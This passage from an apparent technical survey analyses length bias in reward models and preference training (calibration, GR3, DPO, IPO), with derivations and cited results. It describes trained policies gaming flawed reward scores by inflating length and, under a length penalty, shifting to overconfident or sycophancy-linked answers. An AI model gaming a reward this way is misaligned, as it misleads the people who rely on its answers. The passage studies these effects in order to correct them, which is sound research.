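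None of these corrections distinguishes between a user who wants a long answer and one who doesn't. Response-conditioned training (Rc-BT) tries to teach the reward model this difference. It adds explicit length instructions to some prompts and has the model compare how well one response suits the prompt with and without the instruction. Because the response doesn't change, the comparison can't reward length itself. It can only teach the model whether a response's length suits the prompt, and this may not carry over to prompts without a length instruction.

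### Correcting a finished score

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct scores without retraining anything. They treat each score as the sum of a true score and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + b(L).

To estimate b at a given length, the method fits a straight line to the scored responses nearest that length, giving the closest ones the most weight, and takes the line's value there. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The estimates across all lengths form a smooth curve, which the method subtracts from the scores. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about half a minute on an ordinary processor.

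The method assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average in the data used for the fit, so it treats any systematic difference in their scores as bias. When longer responses are better on average, the method also removes part of the score that reflects their quality.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models and the responses in RewardBench. The average absolute Spearman correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character only reduced it to 0.209. The same penalty can be trivial for a reward model whose scores range widely and excessive for one whose scores lie close together. Applying the penalty and then the calibration raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average.

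Huang and colleagues also used calibrated scores to train two policies. Each policy wrote five responses to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt for DPO. Compared with pairs from the uncorrected scores, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for a Llama policy and about 7 points for a Gemma policy. It is encouraging that the correction was still useful after the scores were turned into pairs, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers fitted the calibration curve to the same responses they then ranked, so it didn't have to hold for unfamiliar text.

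### Checking a correction where the policy will not stay

Lamparth and colleagues formalize this problem by distinguishing the audit distribution, the prompts and responses on which developers estimate and check a correction, from the policy-induced distribution, the responses the trained policy writes. In the simplest case, a developer fits the score on the audit data as a weighted sum of features such as length, then subtracts length multiplied by its fitted weight. Repeating the fit on the same data will always give length a weight of zero, so the correction passes the check even if the correct weight for the policy's responses is different.

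ArmoRM's verbosity coefficients suit UltraFeedback, but Matrenok and colleagues saw the length bias return on chats unlike those in that collection. If one unit of verbosity adds 0.3 to a rating in UltraFeedback and 0.5 in another collection, a coefficient of 0.3 leaves 0.2 per unit uncorrected in the second. A policy trained on prompts like those in the second collection can then still raise its score by being more verbose.

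The calibration method of Huang and colleagues had a similar problem when Lamparth and colleagues retested it on five reward models. On the general requests in AlpacaEval, it nearly removed the pooled correlation between length and reward but left the four newer models with a mild preference for shorter responses to the same prompt. On the GSM8K math problems, all five models had positive within-prompt correlations after calibration, and for the four newer models these were stronger than before.

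To see how such scores affect a policy's output, Lamparth and colleagues had each reward model select the best of several responses. This can substitute for training because it also favours whatever the score overrates, and it takes less compute. Calibration lowered the length-controlled win rate in two cases and raised it in two others. In one case, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points. Fein and colleagues had better results with another correction, which finds the direction in a reward model's internal representation that corresponds to length and subtracts its contribution. It improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models.

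A correction can also change the strength of optimisation. Multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing beta by that constant. If subtracting length's contribution halves the spread of the scores, training at a beta of 0.1 becomes roughly equivalent to training at 0.2 on the old scale, and the policy stays closer to the reference model. Part of any fall in response length may come from this weaker optimisation. Benchmarks like RewardBench don't show the change in spread, because they measure only which response scores higher.

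Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases of this kind. By their standard, none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving the policy towards another one. Twelve measured an improvement in the trained policy's own responses but did not report what happened to a stated set of other features. The standard is demanding, and failing it doesn't mean that a method failed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected score through best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different reference models, and then checking the responses for changes in length, expressed confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

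### When pressure moves to another feature

Expressed confidence is on that list because of Lamparth and colleagues' own GRPO experiment, in which a length penalty made a Llama model more confident but less accurate on TriviaQA's open-ended questions. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. The probability that a correct answer carried more confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy and confidence did not change during training in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change, not GRPO itself.

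When a correction removes the reward for exploiting one flaw in the score, the policy exploits another flaw instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, because caveats add length, and that reward models tend to favour the confident tone that remains.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen even with a perfect correction for length. Describe each response by its length and its confidence, in units that give the reference model's responses an average of zero and a standard deviation of one on both. Let the two features follow a joint normal distribution with correlation c, and let the score be a · length + b · confidence. For a normal distribution, the formula for the optimal policy shifts the averages and leaves the spread unchanged:

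change in average length = (a + c · b)/β,

change in average confidence = (b + c · a)/β.

Suppose that a is 0.4, b is 0.2 and β is 1, and that longer responses hedge more, with c at −0.5. Under the uncorrected score, average length rises by 0.3 and average confidence doesn't change. Setting a to zero removes the length bias exactly. Average length then falls by 0.1, and average confidence rises by 0.2. The score rewards confidence to the same degree in both cases, but before the correction, the reward for length also favoured more cautious responses, which cancelled the effect on confidence.

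The correlation c in these formulas is for the reference model's responses. A developer who has measured it only on another test set, or not at all, can't predict the change in confidence from the corrected score alone.

It is less certain whether this happened in the experiment. The penalty was a fixed number of points per token, not an estimate of the reward model's bias, so it may have far exceeded the bias and made the score favour shorter responses. Shortening responses could also lower accuracy directly if the model needed the extra text to work out a fact. Overcorrection and substitution can occur together, and the results don't separate them.

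Length can also correlate with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A preference for short responses could therefore favour sycophantic ones, but in the GRPO experiment the penalty produced no statistically significant change in sycophancy.

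### Numerical scores under GRPO

GRPO trains on the numerical scores themselves, without reducing them to preference pairs. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and computes an advantage for each one,

A = (R − μ_R)/σ_R,

where μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to its size. A response that beats the rest of its group by a wide margin therefore counts for more than one that barely beats it.

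This gives no protection when the score itself rewards length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on chat prompts, using the same reward model as Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the 8-billion-parameter model's average response doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The table also shows results for their remedy, GR3.

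| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

GRPO improved the models' scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, so the longer responses were not just padded versions of the old ones. But GR3 scored as high or higher with about half the tokens, which suggests that most of the added length was unnecessary. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's responses nearly tripled in length under GRPO, and the model's score fell below its starting value.

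The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for length from the score, but Li and colleagues found that this lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. They explain the failure by looking at the advantage. If the new score is R + λ · S, where S is higher for shorter responses, the top of the fraction becomes

(R − μ_R) + λ · (S − μ_S).

The second part doesn't depend on R, so a policy can gain by shortening its responses no matter how good they are, and shortening them is usually easier than improving them. Lamparth and colleagues used a penalty with this additive form, so this may also explain the drop in accuracy they observed.

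GR3, short for group relative reward rescaling, multiplies the score by a factor that depends on length:

R_new = R / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ_mean),

where ℓ is the response's length and ℓ_mean is the average length in its group. With α at 0.33, the value that Li and colleagues use, a response of average length keeps 75% of its score, one half as long keeps 86%, and one twice as long keeps 60%. Cutting an average response to half its length thus adds about 0.10 to the score if R is 0.9, but only 0.01 if R is 0.1. A bad response gains little from being short.

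The comparison with the group's average lets the acceptable length vary with the prompt, so a hard question can still get a long answer. Li and colleagues require that α not give a negative advantage to a hypothetical response with average length and the highest score in its group. They try several values at the start of training and keep the largest that meets this condition in at least 99.9% of groups. During training, response length rose and then fell as the scores levelled off.

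Multiplication works as intended only if scores are positive. If two responses have the same negative score, the longer one would score higher after multiplication because its smaller factor brings the result closer to zero. Li and colleagues avoid this by passing the difference between a response's score and that of a reference response through the logistic function, which yields values between 0 and 1.

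Their argument also weakens when all the scores in a group are nearly equal. R is then almost a constant factor, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, so the advantage depends on length alone, as it does with an additive penalty. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every response reaches the maximum score, but groups of equally mediocre responses can have the same problem.

GR3 leaves the reward model unchanged and offsets its bias towards length by adding an incentive for brevity. That incentive may be too strong or too weak on some prompts, and benchmark scores and token counts would not show a loss of factual accuracy like the one Lamparth and colleagues found on TriviaQA.

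## Turning scores into preference pairs: what is lost, and when length bias returns

GRPO and GR3 train on numerical scores, but DPO and SimPO need preference pairs, so using either of the latter with a reward model means converting its scores into pairs. Huang and colleagues did this with what *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes as the usual method. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a pair. The pair records which response scored higher, but not by how much.

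The optimal policy depends on the size of the gap between scores. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies at the same beta. After binarisation, both models produce the same training data. A length correction therefore changes a label only if it changes which of the two responses scores higher.

Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that DPO and SimPO showed more length bias than REBEL and QRPO because binary preferences lose the signal in ArmoRM's corrected scores. For this to explain the difference, dropping the size of score differences would have to create a preference for length that the corrected scores don't have, which it can do only under certain conditions.

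### A correction that fixes the average but not the labels

In an invented example, every pair has a long and a short response, with the same difference in length each time. The extra text helps a little on 80% of prompts and introduces a serious mistake on the other 20%. The reward model also adds an unwarranted 0.2 points to every long response, which a correction then removes.

| | 80% of pairs | 20% of pairs | All pairs |
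|---|---|---|---|
| Long minus short, before correction | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 on average |
| Long minus short, after correction | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 on average |
| Chosen response, before and after | Long | Short | Long in 80% |

The corrected scores no longer favour length on average, but the correction hasn't changed a single label.

We can compare what training can learn from each signal by fitting one number b, the advantage of being the longer response. A logistic fit to the labels sets σ(b) = 0.8, which gives b = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A least-squares fit to the score differences minimises 0.8 · (b − 0.1)² + 0.2 · (b + 0.4)², which gives b = 0.

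Binarisation can also create a bias against length. If the extra text lowers the score by 0.1 points on 80% of prompts and raises it by 0.4 on the rest, the average difference is again zero. But the long response wins only 20% of the time, so the logistic fit gives b = −1.39. Binarisation biases the labels towards whichever length wins more often, regardless of the margin.

The usual checks on a reward model can miss this. Labels are neutral on length when the longer response wins as many comparisons as it loses, that is, when Kendall's rank correlation between length and score within prompts is zero. In the first example, the Pearson correlation within prompts is zero after the correction, but Kendall's is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. ODIN minimises a Pearson correlation and ArmoRM's correction removes a Spearman correlation, but neither guarantees neutral labels.

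One might object that a policy can learn from more than length. But length can gain weight even in a fit that also includes the corrected score. Let the fitted margin between the chosen and rejected responses be w_q times the score difference plus w_L times the length difference, which is 1 if the chosen response is the longer one and −1 if it is the shorter one. Because the score difference predicts every label perfectly, the logistic loss can always fall further by increasing the weights. They grow without limit, but their ratio approaches the one that gives both kinds of pair the same margin:

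0.1 · w_q + w_L = 0.4 · w_q − w_L.

The solution is w_L = 0.15 · w_q, so being longer adds as much to the fitted reward as 0.15 points of score. The labels don't distinguish a win by 0.1 from a win by 0.4, and the bonus for length gives both wins the same margin. A least-squares fit to the score differences gives the score a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.

A policy that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart has less need for a general rule about length. Suppose the reference model writes the long response half the time. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy under the corrected scores writes it 73% of the time where it is better and 2% of the time where it is worse. The overall share is 59%, an increase that quality justifies. The binary labels also favor the better response on both kinds of prompt, but they would be the same if the gain were 0.001 instead of 0.1. If training keeps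 fitting them more closely, the share of long responses approaches 80%, the share of prompts where the long response is better.

How well the policy can treat prompts separately affects how much of the distortion comes from a general habit of writing more. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give some evidence in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that the policy can't do this completely. They tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began.

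### When the labels stay neutral

Preference labels omit the size of score differences, but this loss of information doesn't by itself create a length bias. If the longer response's score minus the shorter one's is distributed symmetrically around zero at every difference in length, the longer response is as likely to win by any given amount as to lose by it. It therefore wins half of the comparisons.

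The scores of individual responses can still be skewed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat a response's value as an average plus a random part. They prove that learning from pairs ranks responses by their averages if the random parts are independent and all have the same distribution, which must meet a mild condition. Skew cancels because the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is symmetric. Labels become biased when long and short responses vary in different ways, for instance when long ones occasionally contain serious mistakes and short ones don't.

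Symmetric noise can also cause a bias if its spread differs between prompts. Suppose that on prompts that call for short answers, the longer response scores 0.1 points higher on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1. On prompts that call for long answers, it scores 0.1 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the differences are normally distributed, the longer response wins 84% of comparisons on the first set and 42% on the second. If the two sets are the same size, it wins 63% overall, even though the average score difference is zero.

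Random labels can preserve information that deterministic ones lose. Drawing the labels for the corrected scores in the table from the Bradley-Terry model, instead of always choosing the higher score, gives the long response a win rate of

0.8 · σ(0.1) + 0.2 · σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.50.

The long response now wins only slightly more often than it loses when its score is slightly higher, and loses clearly more often than it wins when its score is much lower. Always choosing the response with the higher score removes this randomness and the information it carries about the size of the score differences. The small gains and large losses don't cancel exactly, because the logistic function is approximately linear only for small differences. If all scores were ten times as large, the long response would win 59% of the time.

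A length gap between chosen and rejected responses is not enough to show that labels are biased. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse DPO for a simplified policy whose implicit reward is a weighted sum of response features, up to a term that cancels within each pair. DPO then becomes logistic regression on the differences between the features of the chosen and the rejected response. Each weight's first update is proportional to the average difference in that feature, so length immediately gains weight if chosen responses are longer. If the fitted differences remain small, the weights change in total by

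w = (2/β) · Σ⁻¹ · μ.

Here μ contains the average difference in each feature, and the matrix Σ contains the average products of those differences.

According to the paper, an irrelevant feature such as length can get a nonzero weight if chosen responses have more of it on average, or if differences in it correlate with differences in quality. But these two effects can cancel. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on quality, then for small differences μ equals ½ · Σ · θ, where θ contains the true weights and has a zero for length. Substituting this into the formula gives w = θ/β, so length gets no weight, even if better responses are usually longer. This calculation isn't in the paper, whose theorem is only that the weight is generically nonzero. Length keeps a weight if it helps predict the label after the fit has accounted for quality, as in the example with small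 gains and large losses.

### Win rates instead of averages

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a general result about what learning from pairs recovers. They call anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the learned score hidden context, such as the identity of the annotator. The Borda count of an alternative a is the average probability that it beats the other alternatives:

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b P(a beats b),

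where n is the number of alternatives. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model ranks alternatives by their Borda counts. Fitting scores by least squares instead recovers each alternative's average value over the hidden contexts.

In the example with corrected scores, the two alternatives are "write more" and "write less", and the kind of prompt is the hidden context for a fit based on length alone. Writing more wins more often, but both have the same average score. The theorem concerns a learned score, so applying it to length is an extension. A policy receives the prompt as input, so the context is hidden only to the extent that the policy can't use it.

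To prove the theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues also assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a fitted function that can assign any score to any alternative. In practice, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), developers have only a sparse sample of comparisons and must fit one function that generalises across prompts and responses. The Borda count therefore describes what pairwise learning tends towards, not the exact result of a training run.

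*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which the Borda count and total value pick different winners. It compares three strategies on three queries, and the Borda count gives two points for ranking first on a query and one for ranking second. Strategy A ranks first twice and last once, so it gets four points, while strategy C ranks second every time and gets three. The total value is 2 for A and 2 − 2α + β for C, where α and β are parameters of the example. C is more valuable whenever β is greater than 2α, but A still wins the Borda count. A longer style can win in the same way if it is slightly better on most prompts and much worse on a few.

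The learned ranking can be wrong for some pairs even when the majority always favours the alternative with the higher average value, so checking majority verdicts against the averages isn't enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct such a case, where the ranking fails because the Borda count also depends on how often each alternative wins against all the others. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

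The possible loss depends on how random the choices are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the highest average value available with that of the Borda winner. If s measures how steeply the probability of choosing a response rises with its value, the first is at most

[(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s))]²

times the second. The bound is 1.17 for s = 1 and 25 for s = 10, and it grows without limit as choices become deterministic. Labels that always favour the higher score are the deterministic extreme. The formula is an upper bound, so actual losses can be much smaller.

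Quantile rewards also replace scores with win rates, but they keep some information about the size of the gap between scores. A quantile reward is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than the given response, which is essentially its Borda count against those responses. A wider gap between two responses produces a larger difference in quantile reward because more reference responses fall between their scores. In the earlier example with small gains and large losses, suppose the reference model's scores on every prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each pair's scores lie symmetrically around the average. The long response's quantile reward is then 0.20 higher on 80% of prompts and 0.68 lower on the rest, so its average advantage is only 0.02.

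Keeping the size of score differences is useful only if they measure how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error with fixing dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose the improved response almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would score the two improvements about equally. A typical dataset also contains only one comparison for each pair, which isn't enough to estimate how often annotators would choose each response. This problem affects REBEL as well as DPO if the scores come from a reward model trained on comparisons. ArmoRM is less affected because it was trained on rated responses.

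Whitfill and Slocum measured the strength of preferences directly by asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response in over 25,000 pairs. The answers for two of their example pairs were 6.34 and 0.13, but binarisation would give both pairs the same kind of label. A policy fitted to these amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a DPO policy. Some of that gap may reflect scale, since DPO isn't trained to express its implicit rewards in units of payment.

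Dropping the size of score differences can also help. *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that turning graded comparisons into binary ones can significantly improve estimates of the true ranking. One possible reason is similar to why a median is less sensitive to outliers than an average. If a reward model sometimes makes very large errors, a few wrong scores can dominate a least-squares fit, but each can reverse only one binary label. Binarisation makes the result sensitive to which responses win more often instead of to extreme scores.

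### Near-ties

A small residual length bias is most likely to decide the label when two responses are nearly tied. If they differ by 0.001 points in quality and the reward model adds 0.005 to the longer one, the longer one always wins. In a fit to score differences, the bias changes the target by only 0.005, but in binary data this pair counts as much as one with a clear winner. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training. Later, the weight depends on the implicit rewards of the two responses, not on the gap between their original scores.

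The number of near-ties determines how much this matters. In the table, quality differences are symmetric around zero and independent of length, and the reward model adds 0.005 points to the longer response. In the first row, 70% of pairs are close, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in quality differences, and the other 30% have a standard deviation of 0.05. In the second row, all quality differences follow one normal distribution with the same overall spread.

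| Pairs | Average score advantage of the longer response | Share of comparisons it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 70% close, 30% far apart | 0.005 | 75% |
| One normal distribution, same overall spread | 0.005 | 57% |

A least-squares fit on length alone gives the longer response an advantage of 0.005 in both cases. The labels are much more one-sided in the first case because the longer response wins 84% of the close comparisons, compared with 54% of the others. A correction can therefore leave a negligible bias in the scores but a large one in the labels.

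Most of the training pairs that Singhal and colleagues scored with helpfulness reward models were near-ties. Automatic judges seem to favour longer responses in such cases. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of AI judges, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time when human annotators called a tie and the judge didn't. The rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. This pattern is consistent with length often deciding close comparisons, although the figures are for AI judges rather than reward models, and a human tie doesn't prove that two responses are equally good.

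Noise in the labels of near-ties does less harm if it favours neither longer nor shorter responses. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues add pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant features, and pick the winner at random. They show that this reduces reliance on those features, and warn that always labelling such ties in the same direction introduces a bias. A reward model with residual length bias labels near-ties in the same direction when it always scores the longer response higher.

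Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculate how a tied pair with random labels updates the simplified policy. If m is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses, the update's strength is proportional to (β/2) · tanh(m/2). The update is zero when the policy prefers neither response, and otherwise it reduces the preference. If the label instead always favours the longer response, the factor is β · (1 − σ(m)), where m is now the longer response's lead. This equals β/2 when the policy has no preference, so the update favours length from the start and is as strong as the update from a clear win.

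DPO can also learn strong preferences between responses that are equally good. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) trained translation models on pairs with a clear winner, then tested them on ties. The models gave nearly all tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1, when it should have been near 0.5. The experiment shows that training only on clear wins doesn't teach a policy to recognise a tie, but it doesn't show whether length influenced these preferences.

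The results of filtering out close pairs are mixed but broadly consistent with this, though none isolates the effect of length. *AIR* (2025) reports that moderate score gaps of 2 or 3 points work best for DPO, and attributes weaker results to noise at small gaps and overfitting at large ones. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO did worse than the starting model on SHP, a dataset whose scores come from human votes. It suggests that small vote differences may not reflect quality, so DPO can greatly raise the probability of a response that is only marginally better or even slightly worse.

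### How the choice of pairs changes the length gap

Pairing the best response with the worst nearly eliminates near-ties but increases the average length gap. For example, suppose the scores and lengths of responses to a prompt are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.2, and lengths have a standard deviation of 150 tokens. A response that scores one standard deviation above average is then expected to be 0.2 × 150 = 30 tokens longer than average. The expected length gap between the chosen and rejected responses is therefore 30 tokens times their expected score difference in standard deviations.

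| How the pair is chosen | Expected score difference, in standard deviations | Expected length gap, in tokens | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 1.13 | 34 | 56% |
| Best against worst of six | 2.53 | 76 | 64% |

Matrenok and colleagues tried both methods on responses sampled from the model. The calculation doesn't use their data, and its correlation of 0.2 may be too high for a corrected reward model. Using the average of 0.10 that Fein and colleagues measured on AlpacaEval would halve both gaps.

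Pairing the best response with the worst also strengthens the quality signal. The expected score difference grows by the same factor as the length gap, about 2.2, so the first DPO update increases the weights on quality and length by a similar factor. The share of pairs with scores within 0.2 standard deviations of each other falls from 11% to less than 0.01%. This selection can therefore reduce the bias from near-ties even as it makes chosen responses longer relative to rejected ones.

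Keeping the scores doesn't remove the effect of this selection. Under the same assumptions, fitting the score difference to the length difference alone, with both measured in standard deviations, gives a slope of 0.20 for random pairs but 0.65 for best against worst of six, because selection increases score differences much more than length differences. Using the selected responses individually, as QRPO does, but fitting their raw scores to length gives a slope of 0.39. A fit that could account for every score exactly would avoid this problem, but a policy that relies partly on length as a shortcut can learn too strong a relationship between length and score from selected data.

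*Finding the Sweet Spot* reports that performance doesn't improve when developers draw more samples and still pair the best with the worst. With 20 samples, the expected length gap in the calculation rises to 112 tokens, which could contribute to this result. But more samples also give the reward model more chances to overrate a bad response, so the result doesn't show that length is the cause.

If scores are not corrected for length, the chosen responses can become much longer than the rejected ones. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses a trained policy's implicit reward to score new responses and build pairs for another round of DPO. The chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With a length term added, they were 21 characters shorter on average, so the correction changed many labels. Without a correction, each round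 can reinforce the long responses that the previous round made more likely.

How often each pair of responses is compared also affects the trained policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and only 5 for each other combination, DPO gave the responses probabilities of 47%, 21% and 32%. The best response became the least likely, and the average reward fell. With 10 comparisons for each combination, DPO raised the average reward. A method of building pairs that compares some lengths much more often than others can therefore affect the policy even when every label is correct. A least-squares fit can have the same problem when the policy can't fit all the score differences, because frequent pairs then influence the result more.

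The following table compares the mechanisms across three training signals. Its entries follow from the derivations above and describe tendencies, not measured effects.

| Mechanism | Binary labels (DPO, SimPO) | Score differences (REBEL) | Quantile rewards (QRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small gains and a few large losses from extra length | Favours length | No effect on the average | Usually a smaller effect |
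| Spread of scores varies between prompts | Can favour either length | No effect on the average | Can favour either length, because each prompt has its own scale |
| Residual bias decides near-ties | Counts as much as a clear win | Counts in proportion to the score difference | Depends on how many reference responses lie between the scores |
| Residual length bias in the scores | Affected | Affected | Affected |
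| Best-against-worst selection | Larger length gap, fewer near-ties | Can exaggerate the effect of length | Can exaggerate the effect of length |
| Some comparisons appear far more often | Affected if the policy can't fit every pair | Affected if the policy can't fit every difference | Depends on how often each response appears |
| Very large errors in a few scores | Each reverses at most one label per pair | Can dominate the fit | Limited, because the reward stays between 0 and 1 |

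## Training on preference pairs: how DPO and SimPO respond to length

The loss affects how far each preference pair moves the policy, and losses treat the number of tokens differently. Training on the same labels can therefore produce long answers under one loss and very short ones under another.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Write y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one. The margin is the difference between their implicit rewards:

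m = β · log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β · log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)).

For the optimal policy, m equals the difference between the two scores, so the Bradley-Terry model gives −log σ(m) as the DPO loss for one pair. The reference model stays fixed during training, so the gradient involves only the policy's own log-probabilities:

gradient = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x)].

Each gradient descent step makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, with a strength of β · σ(−m).

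At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio and margin is zero and the strength is β/2 for all pairs. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would raise the relative probability of the chosen response by 1% in a pair whose scores differ by 0.001, and by 65% in a pair whose scores differ by 0.05. DPO starts with the same strength, β/2 = 0.05, for both pairs.

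The gradient's weight, σ(−m), has hardly fallen when the policy reaches the right margin. At m = 0.05, it has dropped only from 0.5 to 0.488. It doesn't fall to 0.25 until m reaches 1.1, and by then the policy has multiplied the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's by about 59,000. This holds for both pairs because the loss doesn't include the reward scores.

### Margins without an upper limit

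If annotators compared the same two responses many times and chose the first with probability p, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of m = log(p/(1 − p)). For a score gap of 0.05, the Bradley-Terry model gives p = 51.2%, so the best margin is also 0.05. But a binarised pair always carries the same label, which makes p equal to 1 and the best margin infinite. The loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it keeps falling as the margin grows.

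The margin that minimizes the loss is infinite for any value of beta. A larger beta only means that a smaller change in probabilities produces a given margin. In practice, margins stay finite because developers stop training early and because a change that suits one pair may not suit another.

Azar and colleagues proposed a method called IPO in 2023 to limit this kind of overfitting. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, give its loss as

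(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where h is m/β, the difference between the two log-ratios, and τ is a setting. The loss is lowest at h = 1/(2τ) and rises again beyond it, so the margin has a finite target. However, the target is the same for every pair, whether the scores differed by 0.001 or by 0.05.

IPO therefore limits the effect of biased labels without correcting them. In the earlier example, where the long response is slightly better on 80% of prompts and much worse on the rest, an IPO fit on length alone gives the long response a lead of 60% of the target, when it should have none. If the policy can instead treat the two kinds of prompt separately, it writes the long response 64% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 80% of the time at τ = 0.1. Under the corrected scores, the share would be 59%.

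### How a small gap in the data doubles the output

The policies that Park and colleagues trained with DPO wrote answers twice as long as those in the training data, although the chosen responses in the dialogue data were only about 5% longer than the rejected ones. A rough calculation, which isn't in their paper, shows how such a small gap could have this effect.

Suppose the policy can change only its probability of stopping after each token. The margin is then proportional to the difference in length between the two responses, and DPO becomes a logistic regression of the labels on that difference. When the effect is weak, the regression values each extra token at

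w = 2 · (average difference)/(average squared difference).

In the dialogue data, chosen responses are on average 3.9 tokens longer than rejected ones, and lengths have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, the fitted slope w is 0.0007 points per token. The policy's log-ratio has to rise by w/β per token, so a small β magnifies even this small slope. The average response grows from 78 tokens to 87 at a β of 0.5 and to 173 at a β of 0.1. At a β of 0.05, the log-ratio would rise by less than w/β per token even if the policy never ended its responses, so the average length grows without limit.

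Park and colleagues tried these three values of beta. They attribute the excess length to bad extrapolation, but this calculation produces it without any, because a small beta magnifies a slight preference for length in the labels. The close match with the observed doubling is partly luck, since real policies can also learn what to write, and lengths within a pair may be correlated.

Their remedy adds a length penalty to the objective, replacing the score r with r − α · |y|, where |y| is the number of tokens. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before and gives the loss

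−log σ(m + α · (|y_c| − |y_r|)).

With α at 0.01 and a length difference of 100 tokens, the initial value of σ falls from 0.5 to 0.27 if the chosen response is longer and rises to 0.73 if it is shorter. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response was chosen.

Park and colleagues sampled 256 answers from each policy and had GPT-4 compare them with the chosen responses in the data. At a given beta, the penalty made answers much shorter and had no statistically significant effect on the win rate. But when they compared policies with about the same average length, penalised policies with a small beta had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and close to 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.5. Raising beta also shortens answers, but it limits what else the policy can learn from the pairs.

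Ordinary and length-penalised DPO also progress differently during training. On the dialogue data at a beta of 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and divergence from the reference model kept growing. With the length penalty α set to 0.1, length barely rose at first and the win rate improved steadily. After two epochs, the penalised policy had the higher win rate, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write more, which the judge rewards, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

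The penalty has to offset the bias in the labels, which can differ from the bias in the scores. In the 80/20 example, the corrected scores need no penalty on average, but the labels give the long response a lead of 1.39. If the responses differ by 100 tokens, canceling that lead takes an α of about 0.014. The same α then applies to prompts where a longer answer is better. The penalty also doesn't give the loss a finite optimum, because it adds a constant to each pair's margin, and that constant matters less as the margin grows.

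### The number of tokens as a cause of its own

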